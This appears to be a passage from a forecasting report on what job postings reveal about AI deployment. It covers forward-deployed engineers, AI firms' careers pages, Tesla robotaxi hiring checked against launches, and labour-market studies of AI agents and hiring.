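Several sources say that installing AI is hard. The engineer in Google's advertisement would deal with the integration and data problems that keep AI out of production. The president of the technology job site Dice tells Fore that companies struggle to turn powerful models into something that works inside their business. Forrester's *Forward-Deployed Engineers Are The Training Wheels For AI Reinvention* attributes the difficulty to organisations whose rules exist only in spreadsheets and in the heads of long-serving staff, where agents can't read them. Most of these sources sell AI, advice or recruitment, but they are unlikely to have invented the complaint that their products are difficult to use.

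Forrester counts roughly $9 billion that four suppliers, Anthropic, OpenAI, AWS and Microsoft, committed to embedded engineers between 4 May and 15 July 2026. This spending shows confidence in future demand, but it doesn't measure how many agents are running.

Uber provides a better example of what such engineers can achieve. It sent 30 of its own engineers to work inside departments such as finance and legal for two weeks at a time. According to Forrester, the time needed for one type of financial report dropped from two days to ten minutes. But Uber already employed these engineers, so a count of forward-deployed postings would not include them. The example also doesn't show whether anyone still approves the reports.

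On this evidence, a forward-deployed posting is best treated as a sign of a serious attempt to deploy AI, though the attempt could still fail or stop at supervised use. Suppliers have records that would show whether growth in this hiring reflects more deployment or difficult installations, such as how long customers take to go live after signing and how many customers each engineer gets running. If the number of customers per engineer is steady or rising, growth in engineers means growth in deployment, but if it is falling, some or all of the hiring is making up for difficult installations. Data on use after the engineers leave would be even more informative, because an agent that still needs them is not yet in routine use.

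### What a fall in these postings would mean

A future fall in postings for forward-deployed engineers could mean that agents have become easier to install, rather than that companies are retreating from them. Palantir saw a similar change with its Foundry platform, launched in 2016. Foundry made the product easier to install by absorbing much of the custom work that forward-deployed engineers had been doing, and many of them returned to ordinary engineering.

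Customers might also hire their own engineers. Forrester expects this, and compares the suppliers' engineers to training wheels. Chris Slovak, an executive at the AI company Unframe, makes a similar prediction in LeadDev's article and doubts that adding "expensive, hard-to-find humans to replace humans" can last. AI could also take over part of the installation. The Information's *Google Says Its AI Can Do the Work of Forward Deployed Engineers* reports that Google already claims its AI can do some of this work.

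| Why postings fall | What a forecaster would also see | Autonomous deployment |
|---|---|---|
| The product needs less custom work | More customers per engineer | Probably rises |
| Customers employ their own engineers | Similar jobs at banks, retailers and hospitals | Probably rises |
| AI does part of the installation | Shorter projects | Probably rises |
| Projects disappoint | Cancelled contracts and falling use | Stalls or falls |
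| The title goes out of fashion | The same duties under other titles | Unaffected |

India may provide an early case. IANS reports that Indian postings were nearly 19 times their level of a year earlier in June 2026, nearly 16 times in July and just over six times in August. Indeed says that demand moderated after June, but part of the drop could reflect rapid growth in postings during the summer of 2025, which would shrink the multiple even if the current number stayed the same. Without monthly counts, nobody can tell how much demand fell or which row of the table applies.

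### Reading AI companies' careers pages

A forecaster can also study all the jobs one company advertises, instead of one job title across many companies. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, does this for leading AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. It groups the roles they had open in early March 2026 by purpose, and compares the mix at OpenAI and Anthropic with that of a year earlier.

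| Share of open roles | Anthropic, a year earlier | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, a year earlier | OpenAI, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and related work | 17% | 31% | 18% | 28% |
| – of which helping customers adopt AI | 5% | 11% | 11% | 17% |
| Research | Not given | 12% | Not given | 7% |

The "adoption" roles, which include forward-deployed engineers, solutions architects and "AI success engineers", outnumbered research roles at OpenAI by more than two to one. Denain and Hutcheson write that 21 chip development jobs made up 3% of OpenAI's listings, which implies about 700 listings in total, with roughly 120 for adoption and 50 for research.

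Denain and Hutcheson conclude that customers are struggling to make full use of the products. They describe adoption roles as growing especially fast, which is true at Anthropic, where their share more than doubled. But at OpenAI, these roles made up about 61% of sales-related openings in both years, so they grew only as fast as other sales roles. OpenAI's growth in adoption roles could equally reflect more customers or customers who need more help.

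Denain and Hutcheson acknowledge that a listing can produce one hire, ten or none, and that a team with twenty openings might be large or might not exist yet. Sales' share of postings would also rise if a company stopped hiring researchers.

Corporate structure also affects how much hiring pages reveal about deployment. DeepMind's vacancies reveal little because Google's existing sales organisation sells its models. OpenAI and Anthropic may soon pose the same problem. In May 2026, about two months after Denain and Hutcheson collected their data, both announced separate companies to install AI for customers. This supports the inference that customers need help, and it came quickly enough to be useful. But the new companies will do much of the hiring, so a repeat of the analysis could find fewer adoption roles at OpenAI even while it was installing more agents. A forecaster would have to decide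 whether to add the new company's jobs to OpenAI's. The new company's ownership has also caused confusion. *The Pulse* mistook OpenAI for a partner rather than an investor, while Forrester describes OpenAI as the majority owner.

### Products inferred from vacancies

Denain and Hutcheson also tried to work out what the companies were building. OpenAI had 15 openings for a consumer device. One was for work on a camera system for a battery-powered portable product, another involved running AI models on the device itself, and a third mentioned a custom chip. Other OpenAI openings suggested that it was working on robots, social products and a jobs platform. DeepMind was hiring for smart glasses and for what looked like a humanoid robot with dexterous hands. Anthropic seemed to be focusing on its existing products.

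Some of these inferences were about projects that were already public. OpenAI had announced in 2025 that it was buying the hardware company co-founded by the designer Jony Ive and that it planned a jobs platform. The vacancies therefore gave no early warning that either project existed, but they did add details, such as the camera, which anyone can check against the product OpenAI sells.

Later events fit two of the inferences about Anthropic. The company had no openings for chip designers but several for people to oversee outside data-centre builders, which suggested that it would keep contracting for computing power. In May, *The Pulse* reported in its industry news that Anthropic was paying SpaceX $15 billion a year for computing. Anthropic also had an engineering vacancy for financial services add-ons. In June, according to Forrester, it agreed a partnership in which Tata Consultancy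 Services engineers would contribute add-ons for its programming agent, starting with insurance claims and lending. The second fit is loose, because Tata's engineers are doing that work and the vacancy may have been for something else.

Most of the other inferences have no deadline, so they can't strictly be scored as hits or false alarms. "OpenAI is betting on robotics" could remain true for ten years without a robot going on sale. A better prediction would name the product, the date and the kind of use, for instance that OpenAI will sell a portable device with a camera by the end of 2027. Even that would be a forecast of a product launch, not of whether customers will let the device act on its own.

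The locations of sales jobs might help predict where agents will spread. At both companies, more than half of sales openings were in the United States. Europe had 29% of Anthropic's sales openings and 21% of OpenAI's, while Asia and the Pacific had 19% of Anthropic's and 24% of OpenAI's. Neither company had sales openings in China, the Middle East, Latin America or Africa. The companies don't publish revenue by region, so outsiders can't easily check whether sales followed the openings.

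### Prompt engineers and agent supervisors

The example of the "prompt engineer" is a reason not to expect too much of a new job title. A prompt engineer writes and refines instructions for a language model. The title attracted much attention in 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, as a possible new profession. Three years later, Hatton and Lowney mention it as one of the exceptions to their rule that employers advertise AI work under familiar names.

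Prompt engineering did better as a skill than as a job title. Many of the US postings that mentioned it in 2024 were presumably for jobs with other names, and use of language models kept growing. A forecaster could have correctly taken the title as a sign that businesses would use chatbots, but would have been wrong to predict a lasting new occupation. Writing prompts probably became part of ordinary jobs, so the title's decline didn't mean businesses were giving up on chatbots.

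The same could happen to forward-deployed engineers, though their work is harder to hand over. A marketing assistant can learn to write a decent prompt in an afternoon, but learning to connect an agent to a payment system takes longer.

The most useful titles for tracking autonomous deployment would be those that make sense only when agents are already running. In the retailer's case, this is the manager who monitors the agent's records. Another of Hatton and Lowney's exceptions, "AI orchestrator", might describe someone who coordinates working agents. LinkedIn lists "AI forensic analyst" among the new jobs that keep AI systems accountable, and a firm would have little for such a person to investigate until it had a system in use. However, most of the 1.3 million AI jobs in LinkedIn's count are for data annotators, whose work often goes into training models, so those jobs are weak evidence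 of whether agents are in operation.

Counting supervisors of AI agents by job title would probably miss most of them. A retailer may give the job to its customer-service manager, and the next advertisement for that post would mention agents among the duties. A search for phrases such as "review decisions made by AI agents" should find more of these jobs than a search for "agent supervisor". The verbs also matter, because "approve" points to supervised use, while "audit" suggests that the agent is already acting alone.

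## Robotaxi hiring by city, checked against later launches

Hiring signals are easier to check for driverless taxis than for software agents, because local reporters record the day a service opens in a city and whether anyone is behind the wheel. The best-documented case is Tesla, which began carrying passengers in its "robotaxis" in Austin, Texas, in June 2025.

### The July 2025 list

On 31 July 2025 a Tesla enthusiast posted on X that the company was advertising for vehicle operators in nine places, which EVXL's *Tesla Robotaxi Revolution Accelerates* (2025) lists as Palo Alto, Brooklyn, Houston, Farmers Branch, Tempe, Henderson, Tampa, Clermont and Miami. A Chicago posting followed in August, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Hints at Chicago Robotaxi Launch with New Job Listings*. A posting for Aurora, near Denver, reportedly appeared that month too, but it is less well documented.

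Many observers thought the advertisements showed where Tesla would launch next. In *Tesla Wants To Bring Its Robotaxis To New York*, Stumpf (2025) wrote that they showed "exactly where Tesla is looking to open up shop". Suppose a forecaster had taken this literally and predicted an unsupervised service in each new area within twelve months. The table groups the places by metropolitan area because several are suburbs.

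| Area (place advertised) | Posting reported | Launch | Lead time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas (Farmers Branch) | 31 July 2025 | 18 April 2026 | 261 days | Hit |
| Houston | 31 July 2025 | 18 April 2026 | 261 days | Hit |
| Miami | 31 July 2025 | 3 July 2026 | 337 days | Hit |
| Tampa | 31 July 2025 | 21 July 2026 | 355 days | Hit |
| Orlando (Clermont) | 31 July 2025 | 21 July 2026 | 355 days | Hit |
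| Phoenix (Tempe) | 31 July 2025 | None by 19 November 2026 | – | False alarm |
| Las Vegas (Henderson) | 31 July 2025 | None by 19 November 2026 | – | False alarm |
| New York (Brooklyn) | 31 July 2025 | None by 19 November 2026 | – | False alarm |
| Chicago | August 2025 | None by 19 November 2026 | – | False alarm |
| Denver (Aurora) | August 2025 | None by 19 November 2026 | – | False alarm |

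The hit rate is five in eight for the July list, or five in ten with the August postings, and the median lead time among the hits is about eleven months. Both results depend heavily on the deadline. Tampa and Orlando opened ten days before the one-year deadline. An eleven-month deadline would have excluded both, as well as Miami, which would have missed it by three days, leaving only two hits. The timing of a launch may also have little to do with hiring. Insurance Journal's *Tesla Expands Robotaxi Service to Orlando, Tampa* (2026) notes that those two cities opened a day before Tesla reported its quarterly results, when investors were watching the robotaxi business closely.

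All five hits seem to have been unsupervised from the start. *Tesla rolls out robotaxi service in Dallas and Houston, without safety operators* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that Tesla used neither a safety driver nor a front-seat monitor in those two cities. Refresh Miami's *Welcome Tesla its robotaxis are rolling in Miami* describes the Miami rides as "reportedly unsupervised", and local television stations called the Tampa and Orlando services driverless. In Austin, by contrast, rides without monitors began in January 2026, seven months after the service launched (Bloomberg Government, *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin*, 2026).

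Some of these launches were tiny. Axios' *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Houston, but there's a catch* (2026) cites a tracking site that found just two cars operating in Houston. Miami's first service area excluded the airport, downtown and Miami Beach, according to Quartz (2026). Tesla did not disclose how many cars it sent to Tampa or Orlando. Two cars can count as a launch but hardly as routine use, and a forecaster who had required a fleet of fifty might have made fewer correct predictions.

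Palo Alto is not in the table because Tesla had started carrying passengers in the San Francisco Bay Area a few days before the list appeared. Those cars had drivers because the company lacked the permits to run them autonomously, and they still had drivers on 19 November 2026, according to Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*. The Palo Alto posting came too late to predict the supervised service, and it was another false alarm for an unsupervised one.

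Tesla also opened in two cities that were not on the list. It launched in Fort Worth on 2 November 2026, according to CultureMap Fort Worth's *Driverless Tesla Robotaxis are now cruising on Fort Worth streets* (2026), and in San Antonio a week later, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Tesla officially rolls out Robotaxi service in San Antonio* (2026). Fort Worth is in the Dallas metropolitan area, so it could count as an extension of an earlier hit, but San Antonio is a clear omission.

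Within the twelve months, however, Tesla opened in no new metropolitan area outside the July list, although roughly forty other American metropolitan areas have more than a million people. The postings were therefore a much better guide to where Tesla would launch than picking large cities at random.

### What the advertisements asked for

Tesla's July advertisements were for drivers on a "vehicle data collection team" and did not mention carrying passengers. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla Robotaxi service to expand to new cities* (2025) reproduces the text. The drivers would spend long periods in an engineering vehicle while it recorded audio and video, which Tesla wanted for testing and training its software. Shifts covered the whole day and night.

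This work may or may not be followed by a local service. A recording of a Chicago junction can presumably improve software that drives in Dallas, so Tesla has reason to collect data in places it has no immediate plans to serve. When a similar advertisement appeared for Queens in August 2025, AFP's *Eyeing robotaxis, Tesla hiring New York test car operator* (2025) described the job as "many steps away" from a robotaxi service. Tesla had not applied for the permits it needed to test autonomous cars in the city, according to Quartz's *Tesla is looking for a robotaxi operator in NYC*.

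Tesla had also placed such advertisements for years. CleanTechnica's *Tesla is hiring for a prototype vehicle test operator* (2021) describes one in Texas, more than four years before the Austin launch. InsideEVs' *Tesla Going On Hiring Spree For Test Drivers This Summer*, apparently from 2023, lists fifteen American locations, including Brooklyn, Tempe, Farmers Branch and Miami. Teslarati's *Tesla boosts its data collection team with hiring ramp* lists another fifteen from about spring 2024, including Houston, Atlanta, Jacksonville and suburbs of Boston, Detroit and Seattle.

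These older lists suggest the July 2025 result was partly luck. Tesla launched in none of the fifteen places on the 2024 list within a year. By November 2026 it served three of them (Dallas, Houston and Miami), and launching in Dallas and Houston had taken about two years. EVXL accurately presented the July 2025 postings as an expansion from three test locations to nine, but Tesla had advertised in more than nine places in the year before.

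They also make the lead times in the table unreliable. The lead time for Dallas is 261 days if counted from the list that attracted attention in July 2025, but nearly three years if counted from the 2023 advertisement for Farmers Branch. When a company advertises a job repeatedly, there is no obvious date to count from, so a forecaster who chooses one after the launch can get almost any lead time.

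Changes in job titles also make postings harder to interpret. In March 2026 Tesla advertised in Houston for an "AI Safety Operator", using much the same data-collection text as before. Anyone tracking the old title might have concluded that Tesla was winding down its testing. By June it was advertising for an AI Safety Operator in Chicago too, where it still had no service ten months after its first posting there.

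### Cleaners, chargers and roadside crews

A taxi service also needs people to maintain its cars, and in about November 2025 Tesla began advertising for night-shift workers to do this. Teslarati's *Tesla job listings hint at 24/7 Robotaxi operations in several states* listed openings in Austin, Palo Alto, Orlando, Tampa, Doral (near Miami), Houston, Dallas, Tempe and Las Vegas. EV Insider's *Tesla Robotaxis* (2025) reported on the openings on 3 November.

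Seven of these areas had no Tesla service at the time, and five of them got it within a year. Lead times, counted from 3 November, ranged from 166 days for Dallas and Houston to 260 days for Tampa and Orlando. The list omitted New York, Chicago and Denver, three of the five false alarms in the table, but included the other two, Phoenix and Las Vegas.

Fleet jobs should be a closer signal of a launch than test-driving jobs, because recordings can be useful wherever they are made, while a car in Dallas needs someone in Dallas to clean and charge it. The signal isn't perfect, since test cars need cleaning too. The advertisement that Teslarati quoted was for the "Autopilot Fleet Team", which could have meant test vehicles. A Dallas version dated 9 November, Tesla's *Robotaxi Fleet Support Specialist (Night Shift)* (2025), named the "Robotaxi Fleet Team" instead, which fits a passenger service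 better.

Individual advertisements give a rough idea of the order in which Tesla hires.

| Job | Place | Date on job board | Timing against launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet support | Dallas | 9 November 2025 | 160 days before |
| Fleet support supervisor | Miami | 7 March 2026 | 118 days before |
| Fleet support | Tampa | 16 June 2026 | 35 days before |
| Incident response | Dallas | 28 May 2026 | 40 days after |

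The dates are approximate. The Tampa job had already been on another job board for more than 30 days in early June, so 16 June was probably the date of a repost. The Miami date may be the day a job board copied the advertisement. Tesla had also been seeking fleet workers in both cities since the previous November.

The incident-response job makes little sense without a running service. Tesla's *Robotaxi Response Specialist (Day Shift)* (2026) describes helping riders, assisting first responders and making basic roadside repairs. The Dallas advertisement appeared almost six weeks after the launch there. Tesla may have placed an earlier one or initially used existing employees. In this single example, though, the posting most specific to driverless operation was a lagging indicator.

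### Texas and Florida against the other states

Every hit is in Texas or Florida, and every false alarm is in another state. Kothari attributes Tesla's concentration in those states to lighter regulation, which let it add cars and expand its service areas faster than elsewhere. A forecaster who ignored job advertisements and predicted launches only in Texas and Florida would have classified all ten areas correctly.

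If the five launches had been spread at random across the ten areas, the chance of all five being in the Texas and Florida group would have been 1 in 252. The pattern is less convincing than that sounds, because the grouping is easy to choose now that the results are known and the launches were not independent. Tesla opened Dallas and Houston on one day and Tampa and Orlando on another, so the five launches may reflect only three decisions.

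The rule would also have been harder to apply in July 2025. New York was easy to exclude because state law limited autonomous cars to testing. Phoenix would have been harder to exclude because Alphabet's Waymo had been running driverless taxis there for years. Nevada and Colorado do not ban them either, and Quartz reported in July 2026 that Waymo was starting fully driverless operations in Las Vegas and Denver, initially for its own employees. Excluding only New York would have left five hits in seven, no better than the hit rate for fleet-support postings.

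Las Vegas shows that both regulation and a company's own choices can cause delay. Tesla asked Nevada for permission to run up to 5,000 robotaxis, but the regulator allowed ten (Popa, 2026, *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10*). The order confined them to the area around the Strip, barred airport pickups and required "appropriate human supervision". However, Tesla did not apply until 5 June 2026, ten months after observers spotted the Henderson posting, and the regulator answered in less than two months. Most of the year's delay therefore came before Nevada had an application to consider, although Tesla may have waited because it expected a difficult process.

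Permit filings are more informative than job advertisements here. The Nevada application listed the county, the number of cars and the purpose, whereas the Henderson advertisement only showed that Tesla wanted a driver. But the filing did not guarantee a launch, and Las Vegas still had no Tesla service in mid-November.

State rules can't distinguish between cities in the same state, but job postings may help do so. Texas and Florida have seven metropolitan areas with more than 1.5 million people, not counting Austin. Five were on the July list, and Tesla launched in all five within twelve months. The other two were San Antonio, where it launched later, and Jacksonville, where it had not yet launched. Using the postings and the state rule together would have produced five hits and no false alarms. However, this result depends on correctly excluding only two cities, and Jacksonville had been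 on the 2024 list.

### What Tesla had already announced

On an earnings call in July 2025, Tesla said it planned to expand to California, Nevada, Arizona and Florida, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla's Robotaxis Are Nowhere Near Musk's Outlandish Vision* (2026). The job advertisements then named cities in those states, as well as Dallas and Houston, where Tesla launched, and New York, where it did not.

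Tesla itself named cities in November 2025, but reports about which ones are inconsistent. EVMagz and Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla confirms two new Florida cities for upcoming Robotaxi expansion* both describe Orlando and Tampa as additions made in early 2026, but also say Tesla had announced them the previous November, along with Las Vegas, Phoenix, Dallas, Houston and Miami.

If Tesla named all seven areas in November, its announcement matched the fleet-support advertisements and came at about the same time, so the advertisements added very little. If it named only five, the test-driver postings had identified Orlando and Tampa about half a year before the company did, which would be the strongest evidence in this case that job advertisements are worth reading.

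| Predictor | Available from | New areas named | Launched by 31 July 2026 | Launched by 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-driver postings, older list | About spring 2024 | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| Test-driver postings, July list | 31 July 2025 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Fleet-support postings | About 3 November 2025 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Tesla's announcement | November 2025 | 5 or 7 | 3 or 5 | 3 or 5 |
| Large areas in Texas and Florida | Chosen with hindsight | 7 | 5 | 6 |

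Tesla was worse at predicting dates than places. It planned to launch in all seven cities in the first half of 2026, but met that target only in Dallas and Houston. It launched three days late in Miami and three weeks late in Tampa and Orlando, and had still not launched in Phoenix or Las Vegas in November.

Tesla's later announcements came much closer to launch. On 28 October 2026, CultureMap San Antonio's *Tesla eyes San Antonio for Cybercab launch as robotaxi race heats up* (2026) reported that San Antonio, Las Vegas, Phoenix and Jacksonville would be next. San Antonio opened twelve days later. Tesla was advertising for an AI Safety Operator in Jacksonville by April 2026, so a launch there before next April would count as a new successful prediction from the data-collection postings.

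### Ten areas and one company

Five hits in ten areas is very little evidence. If the areas were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true hit rate would run from about 19% to 81%. The real uncertainty is wider because Tesla opens cities in batches and areas in the same state share the same rules. The sample can support the claim that Tesla's test-driver postings predicted launches better than random guessing in 2025–26, but not that they did better than a sensible reading of state law and Tesla's own statements.

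Waymo would be the natural second case because it operates in more cities and often tests with a specialist on board before removing the driver. But nobody seems to have compiled dated lists of its local job postings, so there is no comparable table. Such a list would show whether Tesla's order of hiring is typical of the industry, though it would need to include cities where Waymo advertised jobs but never launched.

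These results apply only partly to software agents. Our retailer's refund agent needs no depot or local permit, and it can start serving customers in every city on the same day. The retailer's job advertisements therefore won't show where the agent will be used, even if they give the location of the engineer who will build it. A forecaster can't check them against launches city by city, as was possible with Tesla's postings.

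The distinction between jobs collecting data and jobs running a service is more likely to apply. A posting for someone to label old complaints or test an agent resembles Tesla's test-driver advertisements, which could precede a launch by years or lead to none. A posting for someone to correct the agent's refund mistakes is closer to the Dallas response job, and might well appear after the agent had started working alone.

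## Falling job postings as a sign that AI is doing the work

If AI agents do a firm's work, the firm should advertise for fewer people to do it. A fall in ordinary job postings could therefore reveal AI deployments even when the firm never advertised for AI skills, as when our retailer bought a refund agent as a finished product. But employers cut hiring for many reasons, and some of the biggest arose at about the same time as generative AI.

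### When the fall should come

A retailer that waits for results will cut its advertisements for clerks only when unsupervised refunds begin, or later. One that expects the agent to succeed may cut them earlier, and the cost of hiring limits how much earlier. Suppose it costs $9,000 to hire and train a clerk, who then saves the retailer $1,000 a month, after wages, in overtime and late refunds. A clerk whom the retailer needs for two years is well worth hiring, but one whom it needs for six months is not. The retailer should stop advertising once it thinks the agent is less than nine months away:

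longest lead time = cost of hiring and training ÷ monthly saving from an extra clerk

Jobs that take longer to learn should therefore give more warning. But the warning reflects the manager's belief about the agent rather than the agent's performance, so it is a false alarm if the trial fails and the retailer starts advertising again.

### Inferring exposure from share prices

The most direct evidence on agents and hiring comes from *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, by the economists Borri, Cheremukhin, Liu and Tsyvinski. Outsiders can't see how many agents each company runs, so the researchers inferred each company's exposure from its share price.

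They started with records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of AI models. They counted the tokens (the units of text in which suppliers measure and bill AI use) in responses that ended with the model calling an outside tool, and used the weekly growth of this count to represent agent use across the economy. For each listed company, they then estimated

weekly share return = constant + (agentic beta × growth in agent use) + (market beta × market return) + unexplained remainder

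over 26 weeks, with both returns measured above the risk-free interest rate. The agentic beta is the extra amount by which a company's shares tend to rise in weeks when agent use grows quickly, after allowing for the stock market as a whole. If a retailer's beta were 0.02, for example, an additional 36 percentage points of growth in agent use (one standard deviation) would go with a share return about 0.7 points higher. The researchers recalculated the betas every month and expressed them in standard deviations, so that a company with a score of 1 is one standard deviation above that month's average.

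They matched the betas to 34.8 million US job postings by 1,784 listed companies and their subsidiaries, about 18% of Lightcast's US postings from January 2022 to July 2026. Then they compared each company's average monthly postings over the next three, six or nine months with its average over the latest three months.

Companies with agentic betas one standard deviation higher had 2.11% lower growth in postings over the next six months, after adjustment for the month, the industry and nine company characteristics such as size and sales growth. The difference over three months was 0.87%, too small to distinguish from zero. A company's exposure to AI use in general had no clear relation to postings once the analysis included the agentic beta.

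### The release of Claude Code 2.0

Something else, such as a change in a company's growth prospects, may affect both its share price and its hiring. To reduce this problem, Borri and colleagues studied what happened after 29 September 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a more autonomous version of its programming agent. They fixed each company's beta at its value three days before the release, so that later share prices couldn't influence it.

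Over the following six months, companies one standard deviation more exposed had 4.73% lower posting growth, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.6% to 7.8%. There had been no statistically clear difference between more and less exposed companies in any month from January 2024 until the release. The estimated gap was widest in January 2026, at 7.6%, and was still 5.4% in June.

The fall was mostly in less senior jobs. The estimates below cover the six months after the release and adjust for exposure to AI in general.

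| Type of posting | Difference in growth per standard deviation of agentic beta | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Senior titles | −0.4% | No |
| Other titles | −4.5% | Yes |
| Six or more years of experience | +1.5% | No |
| Less than six years | −4.9% | Yes |
| Expects use of AI tools | −0.2% | No |
| Does not mention such use | −5.2% | Yes |

This is roughly what one would expect if agents were taking over junior work while experienced staff directed them. Advertised wages did not fall.

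### What a share price can't separate

The agentic beta measures how a company's shares move with agent use, not whether the company uses agents. Its shares might rise with agent use because it runs agents, sells equipment for them, or is expected by investors to save on wages. The beta can also be negative, as it was on average for health companies, whose shares tended to do worse when agent use grew quickly. The "less exposed" companies therefore include some that investors may expect agents to harm, as well as those that agents hardly affect.

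To check the measure, the researchers searched companies' later regulatory filings for mentions of AI agents. Companies with a beta one standard deviation higher were 1.39 percentage points more likely to mention them over the next six months, against an average of 5.5%. The link is real but weak, since even a company two standard deviations above the average would have only about an 8% chance of mentioning them.

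Share prices also respond to other news. The 26 weeks before the release began around the start of April 2025, when new American tariffs caused large swings in the stock market. Subtracting the market's overall return doesn't correct for tariffs hurting some companies and not others. But if tariffs explained the result, the more exposed companies would probably have cut their postings in the spring or summer of 2025, and there is no clear sign that they did.

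The breadth of the fall is harder to explain. Claude Code is a programming tool, yet the estimated fall in postings was small and statistically unclear at technology and telecommunications companies, and 6.71% at health companies. The estimated fall was slightly larger for production and transport jobs (2.80%) than for management, business and science jobs (2.27%), although a software agent can't do physical work. Nor did postings fall consistently more in the occupations that rank as most exposed to AI on three published measures. Borri and colleagues take the breadth as evidence that the effect is widespread. But a fall across all kinds of jobs could also mean that these companies had weaker prospects for reasons unrelated to agents.

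A forecaster wants to infer exposure from postings, the reverse of what the study does. In the simplest version of the six-month comparison, exposure accounted for about 1% of the variation in posting growth, which implies a correlation of about −0.1. If both measures followed a normal distribution, a company with below-median posting growth would have a 53% chance of above-median exposure, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The average effect may be real, but a fall in one company's postings is almost no evidence that it uses agents.

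### Two Federal Reserve studies that point the other way

Liu and Webber, writing for the Federal Reserve Board, found no reduction in job postings at firms or in industries with more AI adoption. They measured an industry's adoption with the Census Bureau's business survey, and a firm's adoption by the share of its own postings that required AI or machine-learning skills. They examined postings one, three, six and twelve months later.

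The firm-level estimates were close to zero and, if anything, positive. Liu and Webber do not claim that adoption caused the differences, but if it had, it would have raised postings in 2025 by 0.04% to 0.13%. They think it more likely that the kinds of firms that invest in AI were also hiring.

The industry estimates are much less precise. At six months, the confidence interval for an industry with adoption ten percentage points higher runs from 4% fewer postings to 3% more, so the estimates could easily miss a moderate effect.

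Timing may explain much of the apparent conflict with the share-price study. Liu and Webber's data cover AI of every kind and stop in November 2025, two months after the release of Claude Code 2.0. Borri and colleagues also found little effect from general AI exposure. It is quite possible that AI as a whole had hardly reduced total postings by late 2025, and that agents began reducing them afterwards.

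The New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), by Audoly, Guerin and Topa, compares occupations instead. It uses an exposure score from Anthropic that is high when AI can do an occupation's tasks and people already use Claude to automate them. If AI had caused a fall in hiring, postings for more and less exposed occupations should have moved together until ChatGPT's release in November 2022, then diverged.

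Postings for exposed occupations fell relative to those for other occupations, but the fall began before ChatGPT's release and showed no clear break afterwards. The gap stopped growing after 2023, which doesn't fit a technology gradually taking over more work. Junior and senior postings within exposed occupations also moved broadly in parallel. The researchers conclude that AI may have contributed to the hiring slowdown but was not its main cause. However, their series ends in 2025, so it too provides little evidence about the period in which agents became common.

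### Totals, occupations and rewritten jobs

Liu and Webber warn that a stable total number of job postings can hide a fall in particular occupations if firms advertise more of other jobs. Employers can also keep advertising a job under the same title while changing the work. The invented figures below show both changes at the retailer. "Exposure" here is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up.

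| | Year 1: postings | Year 1: exposure | Year 2: postings | Year 2: exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund clerk | 50 | 60% | 40 | 50% |
| Warehouse worker | 50 | 10% | 60 | 10% |
| All postings | 100 | 35% | 100 | 26% |

Total postings have not changed, while postings for clerks have fallen by 20%. Neither count reveals that the remaining clerks' jobs now contain fewer tasks suited to AI. To capture all of this, economists split the nine-point fall in average exposure into three parts:

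change = Σ(Δw × e) + Σ(w × Δe) + Σ(Δw × Δe)

where w is each job's share of postings in the first year, e is its exposure in that year, and Δ is the change by the second year. The first part is the shift of hiring towards the warehouse, which lowers exposure by five points. The second is the rewriting of the clerk's job, which lowers it by another five. The last part adds back one point, because the rewritten job now makes up a smaller share of postings.

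Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, applied this method to a sample of 9.4 million US postings from January 2021 to June 2025. They used a language model to list the tasks in each posting and classify whether generative AI could substantially speed them up. Average exposure to generative AI fell during 2023. From the third quarter of that year, shifts in hiring between jobs accounted for 52% of the decline, rewritten jobs for 39.5%, and the interaction between the two for the rest.

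A forecaster who counts postings by occupation would miss a large part of the adjustment. Senior jobs changed earlier, mainly through shifts in hiring, while junior jobs changed in both ways. However, average exposure partly recovered after 2023 even as AI use kept growing, which makes it harder to treat falling exposure as a gauge of how much work AI is doing.

Other studies that compare jobs by exposure have found larger falls than Liu and Webber did. *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand* (Cerina, Nobili and Rosso, 2026) used 368 million US postings to compare occupations within the same city, industry and month. After ChatGPT's release, postings for the most exposed quarter of occupations fell by about 8.6% relative to the rest. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people actually used language models, rather than those where the models were only capable of the work.

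The Dallas Fed found a similar effect among existing firms. The more exposed ones cut their postings by 5–6% by mid-2024 and 8–9% by early 2026. This need not contradict Liu and Webber, who looked at AI adoption rather than exposure. An insurer with many claims clerks is highly exposed even if it has never asked for an AI skill, while a mining company that hires two machine-learning engineers counts as an adopter.

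| Study | What it compares | Data end | Result for postings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Webber | Firms and industries by AI adoption | November 2025 | No reduction |
| New York Fed | Occupations by exposure | 2025 | Relative fall that began before ChatGPT |
| Cerina and colleagues | Occupations by exposure | 2025 | About 8.6% lower after ChatGPT |
| Dallas Fed | Existing firms by exposure | Early 2026 | 8–9% lower |
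| *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* | Listed companies by agentic beta | Mid-2026 | 4.73% lower growth per standard deviation |

The mix of hiring may be changing in other countries too. *Generative AI and Firm Hiring Demand* (2026), by Khosravi and Liu, uses 77.8 million postings from 186 countries between 2021 and 2025. According to LinkUp, which supplied the data, they found that firms changed what they hired for more than how much they hired. LinkUp adds that routine jobs are shrinking while jobs installing AI, which require senior skills, are growing. A fall in one occupation alongside growth in another at the same firm is therefore more useful to a forecaster than a fall in everything, which more likely means the firm is short of money.

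### Dating adoption by a job posting

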